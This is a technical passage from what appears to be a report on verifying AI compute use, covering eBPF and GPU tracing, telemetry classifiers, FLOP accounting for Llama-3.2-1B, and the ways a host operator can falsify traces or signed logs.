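To observe the arithmetic itself, a tool has to add instructions to the GPU routine. Neutrino does this with its own implementation of probes and maps, ideas it borrows from eBPF. A stand-in for the GPU driver's library intercepts each routine as the application loads it. Neutrino then extracts the routine's assembly code, inserts snippets at the chosen instructions and reassembles it. Each GPU thread, or each small group of threads, has its own part of a buffer, so thousands of threads can save records without overwriting one another. When the routine ends, the host copies and saves the buffer.

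One of Neutrino's ready-made probes counts tensor operations, the instructions that drive a GPU's matrix-multiplication units. This gives a verifier much better evidence than a list of launches, because it counts work the chip carried out. Huang and Wu compared the counts with those from Nvidia's own profiler, Nsight Compute, and found them consistent.

The overhead was measured on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and an RTX 4090, a consumer one. Light probes, including the tensor-operation count, slowed routines by 4% on average, while a probe that recorded every memory access made them about seven times slower. The slowdown from light probes varied by routine. Counting tensor operations slowed FlashAttention, a common routine for a language model's attention step, by 2.6%, and a pooling routine from image models by 39%.

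These figures cover only the routine's own running time. Neutrino also prepares the modified code, saves the results, and makes the host thread wait until each routine finishes, so the engine loses some of the benefit of queuing work in advance. Wu and colleagues put the loss of throughput at about 5%, which they considered too high for continuous use.

Some routines ran slightly faster with probes than without. Huang and Wu attribute this to the assembler, which arranged the instructions more efficiently after the probes were added. *Warpline* (2026) treats such changes as a weakness of methods that insert probes during compilation, and instead adds its probes to the finished binary. Rearranged instructions can distort a timing, but they matter less for a count of tensor operations, since the routine still does the same multiplications.

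Other tools run actual eBPF programs on the GPU. *eGPU* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) translates eBPF instructions into PTX, an intermediate code for Nvidia GPUs, and injects the result into routines that are already running. The CPU and GPU share the memory that holds the eBPF maps, so the collector can read a count without copying it first. eGPU builds on bpftime, which checks and runs eBPF programs in an ordinary process, outside the host kernel.

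On the project's web page, Yang and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 5% for routines limited by memory speed, with accesses of up to 128 KB. The figure comes from small benchmarks of memory access, so it is weak evidence of how much tracing would slow a whole inference engine under load.

Members of the same group have since extended the work. Zheng, Yu and Yang (2025) said in a conference talk that their method can be three to ten times faster than NVBit, an older tool that modifies a GPU's machine code. The method now supports AMD as well as Nvidia GPUs, but their *Write and Run eBPF on GPU with bpftime* still describes the GPU support as experimental.

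The related *gpu_ext* (2025) adds eBPF hooks to Nvidia's open-source driver at the points where it manages memory and schedules work. It runs on Linux 6.15 with changes to both the driver and the host kernel, so a verifier could not use it on a standard machine without first modifying both. Besides observing, an eBPF program can use these hooks to change a task's priority or refuse to schedule it.

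*AI Flame Graphs With eBPF* (Gregg and Olson, 2025) describes Intel's approach, which combines eBPF records from the host with hardware samples of stalled instructions on an Intel GPU. This approach adds no instructions to the routine, and Gregg and Olson describe the overhead as near zero. Stall samples show where a routine spends time waiting, which is useful for making it faster, but they don't show how many operations it performed.

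### What a production service can afford to record

Most of these results come from benchmarks or short tests. StriaTrace shows what a company can record continuously on a large commercial service. Alibaba used it for six months on two of its main language-model services, with more than 1,700 instances that handled over 180 million requests a day. Each instance is a group of vLLM processes on a machine with several GPUs.

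In vLLM, one process schedules requests and a separate worker process controls each GPU. Wu and colleagues profiled a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and counted more than 10,000 function calls in the scheduler in one inference step. A worker made 3,588 calls in a prefill step, or 953 in a decode step. Recording all these calls would have added tens of milliseconds to each step, and Alibaba typically allows only 50 to 100 milliseconds per output token.

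StriaTrace records 13 points in the scheduler and 32 in the workers. These points mark the main stages of a step and the moments when one process waits for another. To find out what happens between them, a separate tool called py-spy checks every 10 milliseconds which Python function is running.

StriaTrace collects its GPU data through CUPTI, Nvidia's closed-source profiling interface. It records the name, start time and end time of each GPU routine, and the times of memory copies. This provides the execution times that the FOSDEM probes could not, but the verifier has to rely on Nvidia's software to get them.

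StriaTrace was tested on eight Nvidia H20 GPUs running Qwen3-Coder-30B, a mixture-of-experts model. With at most eight requests in progress at once, it increased the median time per output token by 5.2%, compared with 34.3% for Nvidia's Nsight Systems and 83.6% for PyTorch's profiler. With up to 256 requests, StriaTrace's increase fell to 0.6%, because each step handled more requests with about the same amount of tracing. The probes on the host added less than 1% throughout.

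Storage was a tighter limit than speed. Each GPU produced about 1,600 routine records per step, and an average step took 12 milliseconds. An eight-GPU machine would generate 3.54 GiB of trace a minute, or about 5,100 GiB a day. StriaTrace normally keeps the full GPU record only for unusually slow steps and stores only totals for the rest, which cuts the data to about 1.6% of its original size.

Keeping only totals for ordinary steps is sensible for engineers who want to explain delays. But a verifier is mainly interested in those steps, because they account for most of the compute, and would have no individual records to check the totals against.

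One fault that Alibaba diagnosed shows why even an accurate GPU trace needs interpretation. A faulty build script left out the best version of a FlashAttention routine, so vLLM used another version that split the work into larger blocks. The calculation was the same, but each run took about 210 microseconds instead of 140, so a verifier who estimated the amount of arithmetic from running time would have overestimated it by about half. The engineers found the cause because the routine's full name includes its block size.

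The second fault involved speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass. A bug padded the guesses with meaningless tokens, which the main model also had to check, and the typical decode step grew from 7 to 9 milliseconds. The GPUs did real arithmetic on the extra tokens, but a count of tokens served would not include them, so an honest deployer's token count and GPU trace can disagree.

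### Why the overhead figures differ

Wu and colleagues' table comparing StriaTrace with other tools lists eBPF as covering only the CPU, with an overhead of 10–20%. ProfInfer slowed decoding by no more than 4%. The two figures describe different things, so they do not conflict.

The table's eBPF entry refers to OpenTelemetry eBPF Instrumentation, which grew out of Beyla. The team did not measure this tool in its evaluation, and did not specify in the paper which functions the probes would trace or under what load. The team found that OpenTelemetry's Python library could block vLLM inference for more than 100 milliseconds, but that library does not use eBPF, so its delays cannot be used to estimate the overhead of a uprobe.

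ProfInfer's figure is a measurement, but its nearly 4,000 probe hits per token were spread over four threads and more than 100 milliseconds. A vLLM step on Alibaba's servers took about 12 milliseconds. If the engine launched all 1,600 routines separately, a uprobe on each launch would take about 0.8 milliseconds at half a microsecond per hit, or 7% of the step. Probing each return as well would double the time to 1.6 milliseconds, or 13%. Probes at the start and end of each of StriaTrace's 45 points would take only about 45 microseconds, or 0.4%.

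This is a rough estimate, because some of the delay could overlap with work on the GPU, and CUDA Graphs would greatly reduce the number of launches. Still, it makes both published figures plausible. The overhead depends mostly on how often the probes fire, so a percentage measured on one engine cannot be applied to another without knowing what each tool traced. The table's "CPU-only" label fairly describes ordinary eBPF probes on the host, though eGPU shows that eBPF programs can also run on the GPU.

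StriaTrace is only partly non-intrusive. Its GPU tracing and py-spy need no changes to the engine, but engineers have to write the 45 host tracing points into vLLM's source code. Wu and colleagues consider this manageable, since the main sequence of steps in vLLM changed significantly only once in six months. The source changes matter more to a verifier, because the deployer maintains the code that produces the host records. On their own, those records deserve no more trust than the token counts the deployer uses for billing.

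Some evidence suggests that host and GPU records are more useful together. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into a vLLM service on eight A100s and tested 24 automated methods of finding the cause. The two methods that used only request traces largely failed, and the most accurate methods combined several kinds of data. Finding a fault is a different task from measuring compute, but both depend on knowing what the GPU was doing.

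### GPU counters as evidence about the model

GPUs also have hardware counters, and several researchers have tested whether these could support AI governance. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check claims about a model without seeing its weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that WAVE uses 24 counters for each GPU routine and identified inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy.

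The accompanying code, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes tests on an H100 and two consumer GPUs. One test covers the case where a cloud provider runs a smaller model than it promised the customer. The software searches for a model below the promised size that would also fit the counter readings. If it finds one, the readings do not support the provider's claim. The tests use claims 25% below and 25% above the model's true size, and the software should accept the first and reject the second. This check matters for any compute figure that a deployer calculates from tokens served, because that figure depends on the model's size.

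WAVE slows jobs down because it reads the counters through Nsight Compute, a debugging tool that was never meant for continuous use. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so a job that normally takes one second would take between 13 and 54 seconds. No commercial service could run that slowly, so WAVE is suited to spot checks on a few requests. The size tests generate only two tokens. A spot check establishes which model ran during the check, but the verifier would need some other reason to believe that the same model ran the rest of the time.

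### Telling training from inference with basic telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari avoided the overhead by collecting less detail. They used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML), such as power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Taking these readings once a second did not measurably slow the GPU. None of them reveals a model's weights or its users' data, which should make a deployer more willing to share the readings.

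They mainly wanted to tell whether a GPU was training a model or doing something else. They collected about 117 GPU-hours of readings from nine types of GPU, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre GPU. The workloads included inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as something else. They trained a classifier to recognise training from short stretches of readings, usually 30 seconds long.

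| What the classifier had to judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole collection, ordinary and disguised | 98.2% |
| Ordinary workloads that it had not seen before | 97.6% on average |
| Unfamiliar disguises, designed without access to the classifier | 95.2% on average |
| Unfamiliar disguises, designed with access to an earlier classifier | 43–87% |

The classifier did much worse before it had learned from any disguised examples, and it missed some types of disguise every time. It reliably detected the types its training data included, so its performance against a real deployer would depend on how closely the deployer's methods resembled those the researchers had thought of. Training spread across several GPUs was easier to detect, at 99.6% or better even for unfamiliar disguises. This is encouraging because training a large model takes many GPUs.

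False alarms could be a problem when many GPUs are monitored. The classifier mistook other work for training in about 3% of cases, so 1,000 GPUs running only inference would trigger about 30 false alarms every 30 seconds. A verifier could wait for several alarms from the same GPU before acting, but this would help less if an unusual inference workload kept causing the same mistake.

Even a perfect classifier could not verify a deployer's compute total. It could support a declaration that certain chips did only inference, but not show how many operations they performed. NVML's utilisation figure does not show this either, because it measures the share of time in which at least one routine was running.

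Power draw is more closely related to the amount of work, but the accuracy of the readings is uncertain. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that Nvidia's documentation gives an accuracy of 5% for power readings on two old generations of GPU, and none for the energy counter on the A100's generation. Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings with an external meter's, but only on one desktop computer.

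How trustworthy the readings are also depends on who runs the machine. If the deployer rents GPUs from a cloud provider, the provider is the host operator and can take the readings itself, outside the deployer's control. When the deployer operates its own machines, Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the hardware prevents the deployer from altering or replacing the readings. They cite *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) as an attempt to find GPU signals that remain informative without that protection. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses a sensor outside the chip.

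## Turning a trace into a compute figure

An eBPF trace contains names, dimensions and times, but no FLOPs, so the verifier has to calculate them. The discussion here assumes that the host kernel has not been used to falsify the trace. If the trace includes the dimensions of every matrix multiplication, the calculation is simple. Converting the result into chip-hours is harder, and a trace of one process can't show that the chips did nothing else.

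### The arithmetic for one token

When an engine multiplies an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix, the result contains M × N numbers. Each is the sum of K products, and each product takes one multiplication and one addition. The total is therefore 2 × M × K × N FLOPs, as Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* explains.

In a language model, K × N is usually the size of a weight matrix, and M is the number of tokens the engine processes together. Each weight therefore requires two FLOPs per token, which explains the rule of thumb of two FLOPs per parameter. For example, the multiplication that ProfInfer records as `ffn_out-0` turns 8,192 numbers into 2,048. It takes 2 × 1 × 8,192 × 2,048 FLOPs for a single token, or about 33.6 million.

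The configuration file for Llama-3.2-1B on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, gives the dimensions needed to work out the rest.

| Weight multiplications | Size of each matrix | How many | Million FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: queries and output | 2,048 × 2,048 | 2 in each of 16 layers | 268 |
| Attention: keys and values | 2,048 × 512 | 2 in each of 16 layers | 67 |
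| Feed-forward network | 2,048 × 8,192 | 3 in each of 16 layers | 1,611 |
| Scores for the next token | 2,048 × 128,256 | 1 | 525 |
| Total | | | 2,471 |

The total is about 2.47 billion FLOPs per token. Meta's official model description, *Llama 3.2 1B*, lists 1.23 billion parameters, so the rule of thumb of two FLOPs per parameter gives 2.46 billion. The rule is this accurate partly because the model uses its largest matrix twice. At the start of each pass, the engine only looks up one row of the matrix, which takes no arithmetic. At the end, it multiplies by the whole matrix to score every possible next token. If the model had a separate matrix for each job, it would have about 1.5 billion parameters, and the rule would overestimate the FLOPs by 21%.

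Besides multiplying by the weights, each layer compares the new token with all the tokens before it and combines the results. This attention step takes two more matrix multiplications. With 32 attention heads of 64 numbers each, the 16 layers need 131,072 FLOPs for every token of context. A context of 1,000 tokens adds 0.13 billion FLOPs, or about 5%, to the total for the weights.

The compute for attention grows with the length of the text. At around 19,000 tokens of context, attention takes as many FLOPs as the weights, and at the model's maximum of 131,072 it takes seven times as many. One token at the end of a very long document can therefore take nearly eight times as much compute as one at the start. A trace with the dimensions of every multiplication captures this growth, which a token count misses.

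Prompt tokens take slightly less compute. The engine needs next-token scores only for the last token of the prompt, so the others can skip the final multiplication and take about 1.95 billion FLOPs each, plus attention.

A trace can also contain several records of the same multiplication. When llama.cpp runs on four CPU threads, each thread produces one record when the multiplication starts and another when it returns, so a script that added up all the records would overstate the total eightfold. ProfInfer's analysis avoids this by rebuilding the calculation from one thread's records.

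The recorded times provide a partial check on the recorded dimensions. Zou and colleagues found that, on one of their test boards, the running time of each weight multiplication during decode was proportional to the number of operations. If a new version of the engine moved the fields that the probe reads, the recorded dimensions would probably stop matching the times.

### How much of a day this explains

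Suppose a deployer runs this model on eight A100s for a day and has an equally detailed trace, which on GPUs would require more than host probes. The trace shows one billion decoded tokens, for which the weight multiplications total about 2.5 × 10^18 FLOPs. Nvidia's data sheet lists a peak of 312 trillion FLOPs per second for an A100 in 16-bit formats, so a single A100 running at its peak would need 2.2 hours. Attention over 1,000 tokens for each decoded token would add seven minutes.

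During decode, the chip rarely gets close to that peak because it has to wait for data. Nvidia's guide gives the example of the V100, an older GPU that can perform about 139 FLOPs in the time it takes to load one byte. But multiplying a weight matrix by a single token's numbers takes less than one FLOP per byte loaded.

Batching helps because the engine loads each weight once for the whole batch. By the guide's formula, a batch of 14 tokens would let a V100 reach about 10% of its peak on a large matrix, and even a batch of 128 would be limited by memory. The formula ignores many practical details, but it shows that 10% is a reasonable figure for a service with modest traffic.

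One A100 running at 10% of its peak throughput would take 22 hours to process the billion tokens. Eight A100s provide 192 chip-hours in a day, so the declared work would account for about 11% of them.

During the other 170 chip-hours, the GPUs may have been idle or running another model. The declared work may also have been less efficient than the verifier assumed. At 1.1% of peak, the same billion tokens would take the whole day, and a service that handled only one or two requests at a time could easily be that inefficient.

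The trace can help with the last possibility. It contains the batch sizes, and if it also records when each GPU routine started and ended, the verifier can measure how long the declared process occupied the chips. But if that process used 22 chip-hours, its trace contains no information about the other 170.

### What changes the figure

The parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model is a poor guide to how much arithmetic it does. In Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, four of the 60 experts in a layer are chosen for each token, so counting all 60 would overstate the experts' arithmetic fifteenfold. A verifier working from a trace could make the same mistake, because llama.cpp stores the weights of all the experts in a layer as one tensor. The verifier has to use the number of experts chosen for each token, not the tensor's full dimensions.

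Caching reduces the work per input token. If a deployer has cached the first 900 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt from an earlier request, the engine runs only the remaining 100 through the weights, though those 100 still attend to the whole prompt. A customer's bill may list 1,000 input tokens even though the recorded multiplications have 100 rows.

Speculative decoding has the opposite effect. Suppose the main model checks four guessed tokens together with the token before them, so it processes five tokens. If this produces three output tokens on average, the main model does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic per served token as it would without speculation. Making the guesses takes additional compute.

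The number format changes how long the work takes, but not how many operations it needs. Meta also publishes compressed versions of Llama-3.2-1B, with most weights stored in four bits and intermediate values in eight. If the chip does this arithmetic on integers, the operations are not strictly FLOPs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count all training operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision, which avoids part of this problem.

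An A100 can perform 624 trillion eight-bit integer operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate, so the billion tokens would take only 1.1 hours at peak. The chip's TPP, the measure in the American export rule, is 4,992 in both formats because it multiplies the operation rate by the bit length. Switching to a smaller format therefore affects an operation count and a TPP figure differently. The verifier needs to know the format to convert FLOPs into chip-hours, but Zou and colleagues don't include it in their list of tensor fields.

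Repeated work is harder to classify. An engine that runs short of memory may discard a request's intermediate results and recalculate them later. A customer's program may resend a request after a timeout. The chips do the work each time, so the trace should include it, but a declaration based on delivered answers may not. Baker and colleagues suggest that deployers use caching to keep duplicate work rare, so that a verifier doesn't have to give credit for the same job many times.

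### Model FLOPs and hardware FLOPs

Model FLOPs are the operations the model's mathematics requires. The chip often executes more than these, and the total it executes is called hardware FLOPs. The formula 2 × M × K × N gives model FLOPs if M, K and N are the dimensions of the real calculation.

One reason is that GPUs split the result of a matrix multiplication into rectangular tiles and do the same amount of arithmetic for every tile, even if only part of the tile is needed. In an example from Nvidia's guide, a result that fits exactly into four tiles needs six when it grows by 0.39%, so the GPU executes 1.5 times as many operations. Nvidia's library normally limits this waste by choosing a suitable tile size, but it can't always avoid it.

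The engine can also add padding before the work reaches the chip. Zou and colleagues found that attention time rose in steps as the context grew, which would happen if the engine rounded the context up to a fixed multiple. The recorded dimensions would then be slightly larger than the mathematics required, and a FLOP count based on them would fall between model FLOPs and hardware FLOPs.

A record of dimensions is closest to model FLOPs, while a probe that counts tensor operations inside a GPU routine, such as Neutrino's, measures hardware FLOPs. If a declaration doesn't specify which it uses, an honest deployer and an honest verifier could arrive at different totals. The declaration should also specify whether rejected guesses in speculative decoding count.

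Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak performance that a workload achieves. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts each necessary operation once, while hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) also counts recalculations. Baker and colleagues use the distinction mainly for training, where software often recalculates intermediate results to save memory. They treat the two as equal for inference "by default". This is reasonable for recalculation, which ordinary inference seldom needs, but tile padding can still make the chip execute more operations than the model requires.

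### Accounting by chip-hours

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do compute accounting. In the simplest, the verifier counts the chip-hours in which the chips were active and calculates how many of them the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × MFU)

The declared operations for the billion tokens are 2.47 × 10^18. An A100 can perform 1.12 × 10^18 operations per hour at its peak. With an MFU of 10%, the formula gives 22 chip-hours.

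The result depends heavily on the MFU. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. The declared work would account for 2.4 chip-hours at 90% utilisation, but 220 at 1%, which is more than the eight GPUs provided that day.

Baker and colleagues want the verifier to assume a high MFU. If the verifier assumes 10%, it credits the declared work with 22 chip-hours. A deployer that secretly reaches 50% needs only 4.4 of them. It could use the other 17.6 for something else, and its accounts would still balance. Assuming 50% closes this loophole, but an honest deployer that runs at 10% can then explain only 4.4 of the 22 chip-hours it used.

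To avoid accusing honest deployers, Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best MFU that similar workloads achieve in practice, and perhaps helping deployers reach it. This is harder for inference than for training. Training runs commonly reach about half of the peak, but a service that has to answer quickly may keep its batches small even when larger ones would be more efficient. The batch sizes and context lengths in a trace could let the verifier estimate a separate MFU for each part of the day.

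The second method compares operations instead of hours. The verifier estimates the total number of hardware operations from physical measurements, such as power draw, and compares it with:

hardware operations explained = declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

The cautious choice is to set the ratio to one. A deployer whose GPUs execute 1.5 operations for each one the model needs could not then explain a third of its total, even if it had declared everything.

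In the third method, the verifier counts only chip-hours whose physical signature, such as power draw over time, matches that of a verified workload.

The first two methods need a figure for declared model operations that the verifier has reason to believe. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating it from the declared model, data and code, or rerunning parts of the work under a software profiler or with hardware counters. An eBPF profiler could measure the FLOPs for a sample of requests rerun on a machine the verifier controls, and the verifier could compare the result with the deployer's trace.

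*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the last step of the argument. After the verifier checks the data centre's register of chip activities, the data centre has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. How many chip-hours a violation would take depends on the rule. The 170 unexplained chip-hours in the example could provide about 10^20 FLOPs at 50% of peak, far below the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. But a cluster of 10,000 A100s with the same share of unexplained time could reach that threshold in about 84 days.

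### The EU's two estimates

The European Commission's guidelines contain the closest thing to an official method for calculating compute. They describe two ways to estimate training compute, and a provider can use any method it believes is accurate to within 30%.

| | Hardware-based | Architecture-based |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | C = N × L × H × U | C ≈ 6 × P × D, for some large dense language models |
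| Inputs | Number of chips, seconds of use, peak FLOPs per second, average utilisation | Parameters, training tokens |
| Closest inference record | GPU busy time, with utilisation from another source | Tokens processed, or the dimensions in a trace |

The factor of six covers a forward pass, which takes two FLOPs per parameter per token, and a backward pass, which takes four. Inference has no backward pass, so the equivalent formula is 2 × P × D. A verifier who applied the training formula to served tokens would get three times the correct figure.

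Erben and colleagues suggested checking a declaration by comparing the two kinds of estimate. An example in the guidelines shows how far apart they can be. For an unnamed "Model H", which has one billion parameters and took 370,000 hours to train on H100s, the European Commission estimates about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, assuming 50% utilisation. Meta reports the same number of hours for Llama-3.2-1B, but says it trained that model on up to nine trillion tokens, for which the architecture-based formula gives only 6.6 × 10^22 FLOPs.

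The two estimates differ by a factor of ten and fall on opposite sides of 10^23 FLOPs, which the guidelines use as one indication that a model counts as general-purpose. A utilisation of 5% would reconcile them, but Meta doesn't publish the actual value. So a mismatch is not good evidence of a false declaration unless someone has measured the utilisation.

The architecture-based formula also leaves out attention over long contexts. For a token at the end of Llama-3.2-1B's maximum context, attention takes seven times as many FLOPs as the weights. The guidelines would still treat it as negligible, because their test is whether the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Llama-3.2-1B has 1.2 billion parameters, and one twelfth of its maximum context is 10,923. Comparing 10,923 with the model's width of 2,048 instead would have shown that attention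 isn't negligible.

The guidelines are about training, but some inference counts towards their total. A provider that generates training data with a model and doesn't publish it must count the forward passes used, including those for data it discards. It doesn't have to count compute used to evaluate a model. Two identical inference traces could therefore have different legal consequences, depending on what the deployer later did with the output.

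Research on secure FLOP counting has also concentrated on training. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) works through a detailed example in which a tamper-resistant processor monitors the many chips used in a training run.

### What a trace leaves out

A carefully analysed trace from an honest machine supports the statement "this process did at least this much". It doesn't support "nothing else ran".

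Lost events are the smallest part of the problem, and the verifier can often fill them in. Each pass through Llama-3.2-1B involves 113 weight multiplications and 32 attention multiplications. If the trace has only 144 of these 145, the verifier can tell which one is missing and add its FLOPs. But if the buffer fills up and every event from a pass is lost, the remaining events may not show that the pass took place, particularly when the tool doesn't count lost events.

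Processes without probes are a bigger gap. Because a uprobe is tied to one file, it misses a second inference engine installed elsewhere, a different version of the same engine, or a training script that doesn't use the engine at all. This can happen without bad intentions, since a company may run several engines on the same cluster, and an engineer may start a test without telling whoever maintains the probes.

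Broader probes can reduce this gap. A verifier could record scheduler events for every process instead of only the engine's threads, or attach probes to the GPU driver. These records would show that another process was using the GPU, but not how many FLOPs it performed. These probes might still fail if the host assigns a whole GPU to a virtual machine, because the driver then runs under the virtual machine's own kernel and probes in the host's driver don't record its calls.

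Finally, no trace covers a machine without probes. A deployer could provide a perfect record of eight GPUs while running others that it owns or rents from a cloud provider. Before adding up the traces to get a total for the whole organisation, the verifier needs a list of all the chips the deployer owns or rents, and a reason to believe the list is complete.

Because a trace gives a minimum, it is better at exposing declarations that are too low than ones that are too high. If a deployer declares 10^18 FLOPs for a process and the trace shows 2.5 × 10^18, the declaration is too low. If the deployer declares 10^19, the trace doesn't prove the declaration wrong, because the missing work may have run elsewhere or gone unrecorded. For compute accounting, the verifier can deal with this by giving credit only for work that the trace shows. The deployer then has to provide complete records to avoid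 having unexplained chip-hours.

### Which declarations the records could support

| Record from an honest machine | Declaration it could support | What the verifier still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the model and batch sizes | Number of tokens a process handled | The model's size and the context lengths |
| Dimensions of every multiplication | Model FLOPs of a process | A count of lost events |
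| Launches of GPU routines | That a process used a GPU, and when | The work done in each routine |
| Start and end times of GPU routines | Chip-hours that a process occupied | The utilisation, to calculate FLOPs |
| Tensor operations counted inside GPU routines | Hardware FLOPs of the routines with probes | The number format and any routines without probes |
| GPU driver events for all processes | That no other process used the machine's GPUs | Continuous coverage and a check for virtual machines |

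This kind of evidence suits the inference entry in the EU's *Model Documentation Form* unusually well because the entry covers only a benchmark task. A provider could run the task once on an otherwise idle machine, record every multiplication, and repeat the run if any events were lost.

Generating 100,000 tokens with Llama-3.2-1B would take 2.5 × 10^14 FLOPs for the weight multiplications. With an average context of 1,000 tokens, attention would raise the total to 2.6 × 10^14. The form requires at least two significant figures, so even this small benchmark needs a stated context length.

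To check a declaration of total monthly inference, a verifier would need the dimensions of every multiplication on every machine, or a reliable way to estimate them from samples. Driver events could support a declaration that the remaining chips were idle, but only for machines with probes, and only if recording never stopped.

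## What an operator who controls the host kernel can defeat

An operator who controls the host kernel can stop the recording, change what the probes write down, or hand over a trace from another day. A verifier who receives only the finished file cannot reliably detect any of this.

On a machine that hasn't been tampered with, a trace establishes the minimum amount of work a process did. If the deployer could have fabricated some of the records, the trace no longer establishes that minimum. It can still count against the deployer if it shows more work than the deployer declared, because a deployer has little reason to fabricate evidence against itself.

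### What Linux lets an administrator do

*The Linux Kernel threat model*, a May 2026 document in the Linux kernel documentation, sets out which problems count as security breaches. It says that when an administrator gives users access to sensitive facilities, such as perf events and traces, using that access "does not constitute a security breach". A draft that developers reviewed in the Linux Kernel Mailing List's *Documentation* thread excluded from security bugs an administrator's own changes to permissions and settings that deliberately increase exposure.

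Users other than the holder of the root account may also have these powers. According to a May 2026 correction to the Linux kernel documentation, many narrower permissions can give a user the same sort of power.

The threat model covers attacks on a machine by people its administrator hasn't authorised. A deployer that changes a trace on its own machine is using powers an owner is supposed to have, so kernel developers have no flaw to fix.

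### From the probe to the signed file

The table follows a record from the loading of the eBPF program to the signature on the finished log.

| Step | What the record depends on | Who controls it | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the program | The kernel, which runs the eBPF program | Host operator | Records missing, or made by another eBPF program |
| Finding the function | The file at a given path | Host operator | Records about a different engine |
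| Reading memory | The engine's data, which the kernel copies | Deployer and host operator | Altered or misleading values |
| Reading counters | Processor registers, which the kernel sets up and reads | Chip maker for the register, host operator for the reading | Altered values, or a count of something else |
| Reading the clock | The kernel's clock | Host operator | Altered times |
| Keeping totals in maps | Kernel memory that the collector can also change | Host operator | Altered totals or settings |
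| Passing records through the buffer | Memory that the kernel shares with the collector | Host operator | Missing or altered records |
| Saving the trace | The collector and its files | Anyone with root access | Missing, altered or replayed records |
| Signing the log | The key and the software that uses it | Anyone who can use the key | False records with a valid signature |

According to *eBPF Documentation*, loading eBPF programs usually requires root access or a narrower permission called CAP_BPF, which keeps untrusted software from loading them. This rule is based on trusting the administrator and treating everyone else as a possible threat. In verification, however, the administrator may work for the deployer under inspection, and the verifier is the outsider. The host operator can run the verifier's eBPF program as supplied, run a modified version, or remove it later.

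The host operator also controls which file is at the path a uprobe is given. A probe could correctly record every call in a copy of llama.cpp that serves no users, while another engine handles the actual requests.

ProfInfer's probe reads a matrix's dimensions from a structure in the engine's memory. The deployer supplies the engine wherever it runs, and could modify it to store dimensions that don't match the calculation it performs. Even a kernel that nobody had tampered with would copy those false dimensions, so protecting the kernel would not be enough to make them reliable.

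An operator who controls the kernel can also falsify hardware counter readings. Although the chip maker designs the registers, the kernel sets which event each one counts, keeps separate totals for each thread and passes the numbers to the eBPF program. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* similarly points out that utilisation counters, on-chip clocks and memory-traffic readings all come from hardware the operator controls. To rely on them, a verifier would need a tamper-resistant way to read them and monitoring firmware whose identity it can check. The paper notes that neither exists yet.

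The times in a trace come from the kernel's clock. If the trace showed every operation taking half its true time, a process that used 22 chip-hours would appear to have used 11. The verifier could compare the start and end of the trace with its own clock, but this would not reveal whether the kernel had altered the times in between.

A tool can use an eBPF map to count the events it loses. But the kernel holds the map and the collector can write to it, so on a machine the verifier doesn't trust, the count is no more reliable than the trace, and a count of zero doesn't show that the trace is complete.

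Deliberate omissions can also look like ordinary losses. eBPF tools lose some events even on machines no one has tampered with, so a verifier has to tolerate small gaps. A deployer that hides an entire process leaves no gap in the trace of the process it declared.

Once the collector has saved the trace, anyone with root access can edit the file, delete it or replace it with an older one. An older trace is especially hard to detect because it is a genuine record of an earlier workload.

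### Why the program check does not help

The kernel checks every eBPF program before running it, but this may not assure the party checking declared compute use if the operator controls the kernel. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, named after the developers' term for this check, describes two steps. The kernel first checks the program's structure for loops and for instructions that can never run. It then follows every possible path through the program, simulating each instruction and tracking what the registers and stack contain.

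When an eBPF program starts, the kernel treats one register as holding a valid memory address. If the program adds that address to itself, the kernel stops treating the result as an address, and the program can't use it to read memory. These checks don't test whether a recorded matrix width is right.

*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes the kernel's load-time check as reasoning about safe execution. The check protects the kernel from the program, but a party verifying compute use needs the reverse, because it may have written a sound program and then handed it to a kernel it doesn't trust. The check also ends before the program makes its first record, so it doesn't affect what happens to the records later.

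### Why a signed log can be false

A digital signature lets anyone with the matching public key confirm that a file hasn't changed since somebody signed it. If each log entry also includes a fingerprint of the one before, nobody can remove or reorder entries without breaking the chain. Once the verifier has a copy of the log, the deployer can no longer revise it without the verifier noticing. But neither technique shows that the entries were true when the deployer's software signed them.

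Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, explains the problem for logs of AI agents' actions. An operator might tell a regulator that it runs a particular audited model on particular hardware. If someone swaps in a different model, the log can still be complete, well formed and correctly signed, because the software stack being checked also writes every entry. The signature shows that the software had access to the key, but doesn't identify that software.

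The same argument applies to compute records. A collector could sign a trace of one billion tokens from Llama-3.2-1B when the machine had spent the day running a much larger model, and the verifier would still find the signature valid.

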